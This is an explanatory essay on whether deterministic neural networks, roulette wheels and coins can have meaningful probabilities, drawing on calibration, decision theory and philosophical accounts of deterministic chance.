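# What calibrated probabilities mean for the actions of deterministic neural networks

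## What it can mean to give a probability to one's own action

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as an encoded sentence or a robot's sensor readings, and produces numbers as output. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants. Once training stops, the network is a fixed map from inputs to outputs. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) defines this map, for a network with m inputs and n outputs, as a function from lists of m real numbers to lists of n real numbers. The same input gives the same output, so *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) classes a trained network with fixed weights as, in theory, a deterministic system.

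People still assign probabilities to what these systems will do. An engineer might say that a model is 70% likely to refuse a certain request. A language model will give a percentage if asked how likely it is to change its answer. It is not obvious what such a number describes or what would make it correct.

### From scores to an action

Suppose a company uses a network to handle customer support tickets. For each ticket, the system can either pass it to a human (A) or answer it directly (B). The network gives each option a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The system still needs a way to choose between A and B.

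Under greedy decoding, the program takes the option with the highest number, so it does A every time this input comes up. Under sampling, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and does A if the draw falls below 0.7. On an ordinary computer, the draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. Running the program again with the same input and seed therefore produces the same draw and the same action.

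A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A stochastic policy gives more than one action a positive probability in some situation. The ticket system with sampling has a stochastic policy if only the ticket counts as its observation, but the same program has a deterministic policy if the seed counts too.

In practice, weights, input and seed may not be enough to determine the action. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why language models on shared servers can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. On a server, the order can depend on how many users' requests are processed together.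 The system is still deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same outputs, but the answer to one user's prompt can vary with other requests that the user can't see.

### The puzzle

Write s for the complete state: weights, input, seed, the other requests on the server, and anything else that affects the arithmetic. Then

P(A | s) = 1 if the system does A in state s, and 0 if it does not.

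A deterministic network will either do A on the next ticket or not. What, then, would make a 70% probability of A correct?

The worry is much older than neural networks, and Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, puts it in general form. If the laws of a world are deterministic, then the laws and the initial conditions together entail every fact. No further fact remains for a probability statement to describe. A being that knew the laws and the initial conditions would know everything, so probabilities look like measures of ignorance. Loewer quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a deterministic world contains no chances other than zero and one, and that the same goes for any "deterministic enclaves" in a world that is not deterministic overall. A computer running a trained network is about as good a candidate for such an enclave as anyone has built. (Loewer sets out the argument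 in order to resist it, because physics seems to need objective probabilities even where its laws are deterministic.)

An account of probability must allow values between 0 and 1, so we can't simply accept the zeros and ones. A function that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one obeys all the axioms of probability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) uses it as an example of something that hardly anyone would accept as an account of probability. Given complete knowledge of s, this trivial function gives the probability of every action. Either the 70% is relative to something less than s, or the argument goes wrong somewhere.

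### Credence, chance and frequency

"70% likely" is ambiguous because it can express at least three things. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. An act credence is an agent's credence that it will perform a given action. A chance is a probability that belongs to the world or to a system, regardless of what anyone believes. The usual example is a radium atom's chance of decaying this year. A frequency is the share of cases in some set in which an event happened.

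The argument from the complete state is an objection only to interpreting the probability as a chance. The probability could instead be a frequency, since "The system passed on 70 of the last 100 tickets" can be true in a deterministic world. It could also be a credence, since somebody who does not know the seed can be 70% confident that the system will do A.

It is unclear why a credence of 0.7 should be better than a credence of 0.4 when s already fixes what will happen. If there were a known chance of 0.7, the higher credence would be better by Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that credence should match known chance unless one has information that overrides it. Without such a chance, the credence has to be judged by some other standard.

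### Three jobs for one number

The ticket network's output of 0.7 can mean three things. It can be a setting for how often the sampler should pick A. A setting is neither true nor false, and a sampler that doesn't follow it has a bug. The 0.7 can also be a forecast that A will happen on this ticket, which can turn out well or badly. Finally, it can describe how often the system does A over some set of tickets. That description is true or false, and anyone with the log can check it.

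If the system samples its action with a fresh seed each time the same ticket comes in, the three numbers agree. When the probability of A is set to 0.7, the system does A on about 70% of runs, and a forecaster who doesn't know the seed should forecast 0.7. This is probably why people confuse the numbers' different uses.

Under greedy decoding, the network's output can differ from both the chance that the system does A on a given ticket and the share of tickets on which it does A. If the network still outputs 0.7 for A, the system does A on every run of that ticket. The exact value doesn't matter as a setting, because with two options anything above 0.5 would have the same effect. It is also a poor forecast, since anyone who knows both the output and the decoding rule should assign A a probability of 1. The system might also do A on 70% of a month's tickets even though every output that month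 was 0.99 or 0.01. The 70% would then describe the month's tickets as a group, not the network's output for any one of them.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, find a similar confusion in how researchers read the output probabilities of language models. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the probability a model should give to "heads" depends on its aim. If the aim is to answer correctly as often as possible, all the probability should go on "heads", because always answering "heads" is right 70% of the time, while answering "heads" on a random 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the aim is to report the coin's behaviour, the probability should be 0.7. If the aim is to continue text the way people write it, the probability should match how often people write "heads", which may have little to do with any coin.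 Wagner and Abend advise having the model state a probability explicitly in its answer, rather than reading one off the probabilities used to generate the words.

The same ambiguity occurs in models of the brain. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model of speech production selects a candidate word from the probability that a given word was the source of an ambiguous input. Rescaling activity values to sum to one does not turn them into either kind of probability.

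### Calibration and the reference class

The usual standard for forecasts is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the cases given 70%, about 70% should occur. As a formula:

P(A occurs | forecast = p) = p, for every value p that the forecaster uses.

The left-hand side averages over all the inputs that received the forecast p, so it is not a claim about any one of them. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues this point against much of the machine-learning literature. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a version of calibration that needs only counting. For a finite set of cases, let pᵢ be the forecast in case i and yᵢ the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The forecasts are calibrated on that set when Σpᵢ = Σyᵢ, that is, when they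 add up to the number of events. This definition does not require the outcomes to be random, so it applies unchanged to a deterministic network.

Calibration does require a set of predictions. Suppose the ticket system decodes greedily, and a forecaster who knows little about it gives A a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 tickets.

| Tickets | Number | System does A | Frequency of A | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
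| Billing | 50 | 45 | 90% | 70% |
| Technical | 50 | 25 | 50% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all 100 tickets, but its forecast is much too low for the billing tickets and much too high for the technical ones. The set of cases over which one counts a frequency is called the reference class, and "this 0.7 is calibrated" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies it.

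If the class contains a single ticket, the frequency of A is 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.7 or 0.3. To be calibrated on every class, including single tickets, a forecaster would have to give A a probability of exactly 1 whenever the system does A and exactly 0 whenever it does not. This restates the argument from the complete state in terms of frequencies.

A better-informed forecaster might give 0.9 for billing tickets and 0.5 for technical ones. This forecaster also satisfies the formula, since A occurs in 90% of the cases given 0.9 and in half of those given 0.5. Two forecasters can therefore give the same billing ticket different probabilities, 0.7 and 0.9, and both satisfy the formula. ICLR Blogposts describes a similar case with an image classifier that is right half the time. One scoring method gives 60% confidence to half the images and 40% to the other half, while another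 gives 50% to every image. Both are calibrated, but only the 60/40 scores make it possible to set aside the weaker half and get 60% accuracy on the remaining images. Those scores have better discrimination, which is the ability to distinguish cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. Calibration alone does not identify the best available forecast, let alone a true probability for the individual case.

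Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it arise for the main rival interpretations of probability as well as for the view that defines probability as frequency. Höltgen illustrates it with Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped their patients differently could have given her a different figure. Höltgen concludes that every probability is the output of a method rather than a property of the event. The method involves a choice about what to take into account and a rule for turning that into a number.

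If that is right, the probabilities can still be useful for making decisions, as Höltgen argues with an example about umbrellas. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3. Then carrying it has the lower expected loss whenever the forecast of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above that threshold and on the days below it, the total expected loss of following this rule exactly equals the total actual loss. The argument works whether or not the weather was determined in advance. Höltgen concedes that it is much weaker for a one-off choice with grave consequences, because one can hardly expect calibration on a handful of cases.

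### When the forecaster is the agent

The forecaster can be the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that have act credences by design, because they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Standard agents in this tradition have beliefs about their environment but treat their own policy as something separate. The paper's agents are embedded, meaning that they are part of the world they model, so they start out uncertain about themselves and learn about themselves from evidence.

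Act credences matter because of what an agent might do with them, and here there are two main theories of rational choice. In evidential decision theory, an agent values an act by what the act would be evidence for. It asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S),

where S runs over the possible states of the world and u measures how good each outcome is. In causal decision theory, an agent values an act by what the act would bring about. In one version, due to Lewis, the formula is

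U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

Evidential and causal decision theory often agree, but they disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of two psychological twins in separate rooms, who can each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. On the evidential approach, cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too, so it is worth about 3, while defecting is worth about 1. On the causal approach, the agent's act does not affect what the twin does. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, which is higher for every value of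 q. Two copies of one neural network, given the same input, are nearly ideal examples of such twins.

The evidential formula also requires P(A) to be greater than zero, because the conditional probability P(S | A) is the ratio P(S and A) / P(A). An agent that knew its own complete state would give probability 1 to the action it was going to take and 0 to all the others, so applying the formula to any of the others would mean dividing zero by zero. Lewis's causal formula contains no such division, although an agent's credence in the various K may still change with what it expects to do, as it does when the agent knows that it has a twin.

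## A coin toss and a roulette wheel

A roulette wheel raises the same puzzle as the ticket network, although it has no beliefs about itself and makes no decisions. The speed of the spin determines where the wheel will stop, yet casinos base their business on the probabilities of the colours.

### How a deterministic wheel gives one half

Gallow (2021), in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, works through a simplified wheel. It has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, and a fixed pointer that sits at the start of a black pocket before the spin. The croupier sets the wheel turning at V degrees per second, and friction takes δ degrees per second off that speed every second. The wheel therefore stops after V/δ seconds, by which time it has turned through V²/2δ degrees. Each pocket is 10 degrees wide, so a turn of 0 to 10 degrees gives black, a turn of 10 to 20 gives red,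 and so on, however many times the wheel goes round. Black wins when

(V²/2δ) mod 20 < 10,

where "mod 20" means the remainder after division by 20. Nothing in this rule is random.

To put numbers in, let δ be 10 and let the croupier's speeds range evenly from 300 to 400 degrees per second. The slowest spin turns the wheel 4,500 degrees and the fastest turns it 8,000. That is a difference of 350 pockets, half of them black. Each pocket corresponds to a narrow band of speeds, about a third of a degree per second wide at the slow end and a quarter at the fast end. The bands alternate, so very nearly half the speeds give black. (The exact share is about 50.02%, because each black band is slightly wider than the red band that follows it.)

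The result hardly depends on the speeds being evenly spread. If fast spins are more common than slow ones, with the frequency rising in a straight line from zero at 300 to a maximum at 400, black still comes up 49.9% of the time. Measuring the speed doesn't help much to predict the color unless the measurement is very precise. If someone knew only that the speed was between 345 and 355, that range would still contain about 35 alternating bands, and black would take up between 48% and 52% of it.

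Henri Poincaré turned this observation into a general technique, the method of arbitrary functions. Start with a probability distribution over the initial conditions, work out which of them lead to the outcome, and add up their probabilities:

P(black) = P(V lies in a black band).

If small changes in the initial conditions flip the outcome back and forth, almost any smooth distribution over those conditions gives nearly the same probabilities. The method also gives sensible answers for unfair devices. For example, if the black parts of the wheel have more friction than the red parts, black gets a probability above one half.

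The weak point is "almost any". A croupier who could keep every spin between 300 and 300.3 degrees per second would get black every time. A distribution with spikes across the whole range from 300 to 400, one on each black band and nothing in between, would also give black a probability of 1. Other choices of spikes can give black any probability.

Some mathematicians get round this by taking a limit. As the number of pockets goes to infinity, or friction goes to zero, even a spiky distribution gives black a probability of one half, provided that it doesn't put positive probability on any single exact speed. Gallow objects that real wheels turn slowly, and that it is unclear why a fact about infinitely fast or frictionless wheels should affect what frequencies we expect from real ones. The alternative is to exclude spiky distributions, but that needs a justification. If the justification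 is that croupiers' speeds have a smooth *chance* distribution, then we have only derived the chance of black from the chances of the speeds, and we still haven't explained how a deterministic world could contain any chances.

### 350,757 coin flips

A coin works much the same way. In a standard model, a coin tossed upward at speed U and spinning at A degrees per second turns 2AU/g degrees before it comes back down, where g is gravitational acceleration. Small changes in U or A change the result from heads to tails or back, so the model predicts 50% heads whichever side starts up.

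Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery refined the model in 2007 to include the wobble of a coin flipped by a person. The axis of the spin moves, so the coin doesn't turn perfectly end over end and spends more of its flight with its starting side up. After measuring a small number of real flips, the three predicted that a coin would land on the side it started on about 51% of the time.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, some of them in sessions of up to 12 hours. They flipped in runs of about 100. Each run began with a randomly chosen side up, and every later flip began with whichever side had just landed up. The flippers caught the coin in the hand, repeated any flip they failed to catch, and filmed themselves.

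The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, which is about nine standard deviations above an even split. They landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0%.

Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The four people above 53% had each done fewer than 4,000 flips, and without them the overall rate falls to 50.6%. The bias also shrank with practice. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the same-side rate began at about 51.5% and that around 10,000 flips might eliminate the bias, perhaps because practised flippers wobble the coin less. The flippers knew which hypothesis they were testing, which is a legitimate worry, though deliberate manipulation seems unlikely. The films weren't good enough to measure wobble, so its role in these flips remains an inference.

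Three people could forecast these flips differently. The first doesn't know which side starts up and gives heads 50%. The second sees the starting side and gives that side 50.8%. The third also knows that the flipper is the one whose coins landed on their starting side at the highest rate, 1,682 of 2,800 flips, and gives that side 60%. Like the two forecasts for the billing tickets, each is calibrated over the flips it applies to.

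The better-informed forecasters can make money, however. A one-dollar bet on the starting side at even odds earns about 1.5 cents per flip over the whole dataset, and about 20 cents per flip with that one flipper. Someone who doesn't know the starting side has no bet worth making. (The 60% comes from the very flips that it forecasts, so it would probably do worse on new ones, especially given the practice effect.)

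A forecaster who knew the launch exactly could do better still. Diaconis and colleagues built a coin-tossing machine that controls the launch so finely that the coin lands with the same side up as it started. As Gallow says, it is very hard to see the result as a matter of chance. But a human hand might happen to give the coin exactly the same launch. The physics would then be the same, and only the onlookers' knowledge would differ.

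Whether a die is fair depends on how its weight is distributed, so a casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody knew about the loading. An account of these probabilities has to explain both why the machine's 50% seems to measure only ignorance and why a die's fairness doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

### The case against deterministic chance

Lewis held that a coin in a deterministic world cannot have a 50% chance of landing heads, but he gave little argument for this. In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer (2007) gives one. He lists what chances are supposed to do, such as guide credence, and argues that in a deterministic world only chances of 0 or 1 can do these things.

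The best-known part of the argument uses the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences of a reasonable person before any evidence comes in. Lewis's principle is that

C(A | the chance of A at time t is x, and E) = x

for any admissible evidence E. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, quotes Lewis's own illustration. A gambler is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, even though its weight is off centre and it has landed heads on 86 of its last 100 tosses. The gambler should still be 50% confident of heads. The track record would normally matter as evidence about the chance, but here the gambler already knows the chance.

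Lewis took two kinds of information to be generally admissible: the complete history of the world up to time t, which we can call H, and the laws of nature, L. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out how Schaffer gets a contradiction from this. Applied to the wheel just after the croupier lets go, the argument goes:

1. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that the chance of black is 0.5.
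2. H and L are admissible, so C(black | the chance of black is 0.5, and H and L) = 0.5.
3. H includes the speed of the spin, and L fixes where a wheel with that speed stops. Together they entail either that black wins or that it doesn't.
4. The credence in step 2 must therefore be 1 or 0, which contradicts step 2.

Schaffer also appeals to a link between chance and possibility. If black has some chance of winning, it should be possible for black to win in the circumstances. Schaffer takes this to mean that black wins in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now. If the wheel is going to stop on red, determinism rules out any such world. Finally, he holds that chances should follow from the laws together with history, and that deterministic laws yield only chances of zero or one.

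### What counts as admissible

Carl Hoefer replied to the argument from the Principal Principle in 2007 that H and L are not admissible, and Glynn endorses this reply. If H and L together entail that black wins, they contain all the information there could be about whether black wins, and that information doesn't come by way of black's chance. They are therefore inadmissible by Lewis's own definition, so step 2 is false and the argument fails.

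The reply is logically sound, but it has a drawback. Lyon argues that the point of Lewis's example is that once someone knows the chance, nothing else they learn about the past should change their credence. The wheel's probability of one half fails this test, because a gambler who learns the speed to two decimal places should abandon the 50% at once, even though the speed is by then a fact about the past.

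Lyon also shows that determinism isn't the main difficulty. Statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the motion of particles, assigns probabilities now to the arrangements the particles might be in now. The complete history up to now already includes the actual arrangement, so a contradiction follows from history alone, without any laws, and would follow in an indeterministic world too. Anyone who calls these probabilities chances must accept that some facts about the past are inadmissible. On the standard view of radioactive decay, by contrast, no fact about an atom's past would improve a forecast based on its chance of decaying.

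### Chances as summaries of patterns

Defenders of deterministic chance can reply that the supposedly purer kind of chance is harder to understand. *Objective chance* (Hoefer, 2016) considers the view that some chances are basic features of the world that nothing else explains. It is hard to say what would distinguish a world where such a chance is 0.4 from one where it is 0.55. The frequency of the outcome can't distinguish them, since frequencies can differ from chances. Saying that the frequency in a long series would *very probably* be close to 0.4 doesn't help, because it uses the notion it was supposed to explain. Gambling devices are easier to understand, because we can probably treat them as deterministic systems whose initial conditions vary in a reliably random way.

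Humean accounts, named after David Hume, apply a similar thought to chance in general. They treat laws and chances as summaries of what actually happens, not as something that makes it happen. In Lewis's version, the laws come from the true system that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with events, and the chances are the probabilities that this system assigns.

Loewer argues that, whatever Lewis thought, this theory allows deterministic worlds to have chances between zero and one. His example is a system that combines Newton's laws, the claim that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and a uniform probability distribution over the exact states it could have begun in. This system is short and implies a great deal, including how likely an ice cube is to melt in warm water. If it is the best system, there is as much reason to call its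 probabilities chances as there is for any others. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, agrees that Lewis's core views allow such chances and thinks that accepting them would improve those views.

Schaffer objects that a rival system would be more informative if it replaced the probability distribution with a statement of the exact initial state, because it would then entail every detail of history. Glynn answers that the rival would still lack important information, because it would give the path of every particle in every spin but not the chances that hold whenever someone spins a wheel of this kind. It is also unclear how simple the rival is, since Lewis's theory doesn't settle whether the exact initial state counts as one extra proposition or infinitely many.

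Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, raises a different problem. Loewer's distribution covers worlds with the same laws but different exact initial states. Bradley argues that if one of these worlds is possible from the standpoint of another, the laws aren't really deterministic, and if it isn't, the chances aren't genuine. The first claim seems unjustified, because on Bradley's own definition determinism requires only that worlds with the same laws match at all times if they match at one time. Two worlds that start out differently need never match. The Humean does have to admit that a losing colour could have won only if the past had been slightly different, but this is less than Schaffer asks for.

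If the chance of heads summarises the actual pattern of tosses, then coins with a chance of one half could not land heads on every toss in history. Most people would say that such a run is extremely unlikely but possible. Gallow points out that Lewis found this consequence of his own view peculiar.

### Chances at different levels

Glynn agrees that chances come from laws but argues that these need not be the laws of fundamental physics. Suppose someone crosses two pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive version of each gene for pea shape and pea colour. Mendel's laws of inheritance give each offspring a 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875 chance of having round green peas. Biologists test these laws, and use them to predict and explain, without first finding out whether physics is deterministic.

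Philosophers already treat chance as relative to a proposition, a time and a possible world. Glynn adds a level of description. At the level of genetics, the chance of round green peas is 0.1875. At the level of particles, in a deterministic world, it is 0 or 1. These numbers no more conflict than a 30% chance of rain on Monday conflicts with a 60% chance by Tuesday. (List and Pivato have since given a formal model of chances at different levels.)

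The same idea answers the argument from possibility, because Mendel's laws allow both outcomes. Schaffer can insist that an outcome must be possible given *all* the laws, but Glynn has a good counterexample. Suppose the state of the particles makes round green peas almost certain, and only an extremely unlikely quantum event could produce anything else. The genetic chance of some other result is still 0.8125, and Schaffer's principle allows this because that result is barely possible. Now suppose the laws rule out the quantum event. The chance would have to drop from 0.8125 to 0, which is hard to believe when almost nothing has changed.

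However, distinguishing levels of chance doesn't settle which chance should guide someone's beliefs. Glynn concedes that someone who knew the chances at every level in a deterministic world should presumably follow the chance at the fundamental level, but his version of the Principal Principle doesn't imply this.

The argument over possibility may also be unproductive. Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, observes that "possible" can mean compatible with the exact state of the world or compatible with a coarser description of it, and that each side picks the reading it needs. He instead proposes testing whether the outcome is settled, since nothing has a chance of happening once it is settled that it won't. If someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, their chance of reaching the centre by noon might rise or fall with every turn. Once they reach it at 11:49, the chance is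 1 because the matter is settled.

In a deterministic world, the result seems to be settled once the wheel is spinning, so the losing colour would have no chance. Defenders of deterministic chance can reply that the result remains unsettled until the wheel stops. Eagle thinks that they have principled ways to resist the argument, but that they may have to give up more than in the argument over possibility.

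### Reasonable starting credences

These replies leave open why a smooth distribution over the wheel's speeds is the right one to use. Gallow looks for the answer in rational belief, following a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage noticed that people with very different opinions about V would still nearly agree on the probability of black, as long as none of them was too sure of V. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, developed this into a concept of chance compatible with deterministic laws. In a later version, Myrvold used the credences that someone who understood the mechanism could reasonably have. Gallow objects that a person with a good tip that black will win might reasonably have a spiky distribution over speeds. The tip should change their confidence in black, but it doesn't change the wheel's chances.

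Gallow therefore uses only credences that would be reasonable before any evidence at all. If f is a credence function of this kind, then

Ch(black) = f(V lies in a black band | the wheel obeys the equation).

This requirement excludes the spikes. Without evidence, it would be unreasonable to be much more confident that the speed is between 300 and 300.3 than between 300.3 and 300.6. The requirement is weaker than equal confidence in every speed.

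On this view, a statement about chance combines a fact about how a device works with a claim about what it is reasonable to expect from such a device. This accounts for the loaded die, because loading changes how the die behaves whether or not anyone knows about it. It also yields a version of the Principal Principle in which precise information about the speed is inadmissible.

One of Gallow's examples is close to the way a computer samples an action. A slot machine contains a pseudo-random generator, which produces each number from the last by the rule

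Sₙ₊₁ = (aSₙ + b) mod 1,

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The machine pays out when the number falls between 0.222 and 0.223. About one in a thousand of all the possible seeds leads to a payout on the 300th pull. But the owners chose the seed by rolling a die to pick from six candidates, and exactly one of those six leads to a payout on that pull.

According to Gallow, the payout has both a chance of 1/1000 and a chance of 1/6, because each follows from a correct description of how the payout comes about. Anyone who knows the whole story should still be 1/6 confident, since about 1,000 of 6,000 machines set up like this would pay out, not 6. On Gallow's account, the chance of 1/6 should guide their confidence because information about the six candidates is also information about the seed, which makes it inadmissible relative to the chance of 1/1000, whereas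 the generator's rule reveals nothing about how the die will land, so knowing it gives no reason to depart from 1/6.

The account depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Gallow is inclined to treat it as a basic fact about rationality that spiky credences are unreasonable. He also assumes that each proposition has a single rational starting credence, though its value may be vague. Someone who thinks all consistent starting credences are equally good will not find chances here.

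Another of Loewer's objections to accounts of this sort is that ignorance about the particles in a gas can't explain how the gas behaves. Gallow agrees. The wheel's mechanism explains why about half of all spins give black, and the claim about credences shows only that this was to be expected. That may be part of what makes the explanation a good one, but credences don't affect how the wheel moves.

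### Neither chance nor credence

Lyon argues that the probabilities of statistical mechanics are objective but are not chances. For example, the explanation for why an ice cube melted in warm water is that nearly all the arrangements its particles might have been in lead to melting. Schaffer regards the probabilities here as a measure of our ignorance about the real explanation, which is the exact physical process. But the statistical explanation gives some probability to the arrangements in which the cube stays frozen, even though we can exclude them because we know it melted.

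By contrast, the statement that an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs does express ignorance about the right explanation, and nobody who makes it leaves some probability that the dinosaurs are still alive. Schaffer suggested to Lyon that the ice cube's probabilities might reflect what we knew before it melted. Lyon thinks this may work for predictions, but that it makes the ice cube case quite unlike the dinosaur case and so undermines Schaffer's account of the explanation.

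He calls these "counterfactual probabilities" because they describe what would have happened if the details had been different. He compares them with Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that won't go through a round hole. One could list the particles that blocked the peg, but the list wouldn't show, as the shapes do, that other particles would have blocked it if someone had turned it. Similarly, it is a fact about the wheel that about half the speeds close to the actual one give black, whatever the actual speed was. Bradley is not persuaded that this makes a third kind of probability, and sees little more in it than the distinction between fundamental and higher-level chances.

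### How much of the dispute is verbal

All these accounts can give black a probability of about one half, and none of them implies that someone who learns the exact speed should keep a credence of one half. Schaffer could accept the same number and call it an epistemic probability. Gallow says that if an opponent accepts all his claims with "chance" replaced by "epistemic probability", they disagree only about how to use the word "chance". Lyon likewise suggests that it might be best to drop the word and talk about the probabilities in particular theories.

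People still disagree about whether these probabilities depend on the world and help to explain what happens in it. The coin study is a useful test. An exact description of all 350,757 launches, together with the laws of mechanics, would entail that the coins landed as they started 178,079 times. But that total would not show that wobbling makes a coin more likely to land as it started, or that a new group of beginners should expect a similar excess of same-side landings. To know either, we need to know how the result varies across the launches that people tend to produce, which is a fact about coins and hands whether or not anyone counts the results.

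## A deterministic map described at two levels

In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) use a system simple enough to work through with pencil and paper, unlike a coin toss, where nobody can list every possible launch and its result. The system's state is a single number that changes by a deterministic rule. They argue that the system has no chances except 0 and 1 at the level of exact numbers, but can have chances of one half at a coarser level.

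### One number, two letters

The state s lies between 0 and 1. At each step it changes to

f(s) = 2s if s ≤ ½, and f(s) = 2 − 2s if s > ½.

Starting from 1/7, the state runs 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7 and so on. Suppose an observer can see only whether the number is above ½, and writes B when it is and A when it isn't. The record begins A, A, B, B, A, B.

The first four letters don't determine the fifth. Every starting state between 1/8 and 3/16 gives A, A, B, B, but the next letter is A for states below the midpoint, 5/32, and B for states above it. For example, the fifth letter is A if the starting state is 1/7, or about 0.143. It is B if the starting state is 0.16, because the states are then 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 0.72, 0.56.

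The same happens with every finite record, because each step doubles the distance between two states in the same half of the interval. The first t letters narrow the starting state to a range 1/2ᵗ wide, and after t steps that range has stretched to cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The next letter is A for half of that interval and B for the other half, whatever the first t letters were.

The widths also suggest a probability. There are 2ᵗ possible records of t letters, and each comes from an interval of the same width. If chance goes by width, each record has a chance of 1/2ᵗ, and each new letter has a chance of ½ of being A regardless of the letters before it. An observer who sees only letters might as well be watching a fair coin. (List and Pivato also say that every infinite sequence of As and Bs occurs, which is slightly too strong. No record ends B, B, A, A, A and so on for ever,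 because only the state 0 gives A for ever, only 1 leads into 0 from outside, and only ½, which counts as A, leads to 1. The argument needs only finite records.)

List and Pivato concede in a footnote that chances could be assigned to the possible records in many ways other than by width. They prefer width because the assignment stays the same if A and B swap places, and they say that their argument needs only one assignment that could count as a chance. This still doesn't explain why chance should go by width, and the smooth distribution of speeds left the same gap in the roulette case. The starting state 1/7 is itself an exception to the fair-coin pattern. After its first letter, its record repeats A, B, B for ever, so two thirds of the letters are B. Nearly all starting states give equal shares in the long run, but "nearly all" here means "all except a set of zero width", which already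 takes width to be the right measure.

### Levels, histories and coarse-graining

List and Pivato put the example into a general framework. A history is a path through a system's possible states over time, and the system's laws allow some histories and exclude others. A history is deterministic if, at every time, the laws allow only one continuation of its past up to then. Otherwise it is indeterministic.

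Coarse-graining sorts the detailed states into groups and treats each group as one higher-level state. In the example, numbers up to ½ become A and the rest become B. Doing this at every step turns a sequence of numbers into a sequence of letters, which is a higher-level history. Each number determines its letter, but many numbers share the same letter. Several histories that never branch at the level of numbers can therefore have the same letters for a while and then different ones, which is all that higher-level branching means.

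Chances also belong to a level in this framework. List and Pivato write

Pr_{h,t}(E)

for the chance of an event E at time t in history h. At the lower level, h is a sequence of numbers and E is a set of such sequences. At the higher level, both consist of letters. Suppose someone objects that the next letter can't have a chance of ½ of being A, because the state is now 2/7 and 2/7 always leads to B. According to List and Pivato, the objector has made a category mistake, putting a fact about numbers into a function that accepts only facts about letters.

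Hoefer and Glynn reply to Schaffer's argument by calling the detailed past inadmissible. List and Pivato instead count *all* facts about the past as admissible, provided that they belong to the same level as the chance. No earlier letter would give the observer a reason to depart from ½, so the higher-level chance passes the test that Lyon thought deterministic chances must fail. List and Pivato also accept all of Schaffer's requirements on chance except the one about causation, which they replace, and they apply the requirements to each chance at its own level.

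### A test for probabilities that only express ignorance

The framework comes with a test. Take a probability strictly between 0 and 1 that someone gives to an event E at time t. It is purely epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing information alone, if

Pr(E | hₜ) = 0 or 1,

where hₜ is the complete history up to t at the chosen level.

In List and Pivato's example, a gambler is about to throw two dice. The chance of a pair of ones is 1/36, even given a complete history of the table in everyday terms. After the throw, a barrier hides the dice from you. You still give a pair of ones 1/36, but that probability is now purely epistemic, because the everyday history includes how the dice landed. The same distinction applies to the letters. An observer who missed the third letter and gives ½ to its having been A is missing part of the record, but one who has read every letter so far and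 gives ½ to the next being A has all the information available at the level of letters. At the level of numbers, both probabilities are purely epistemic.

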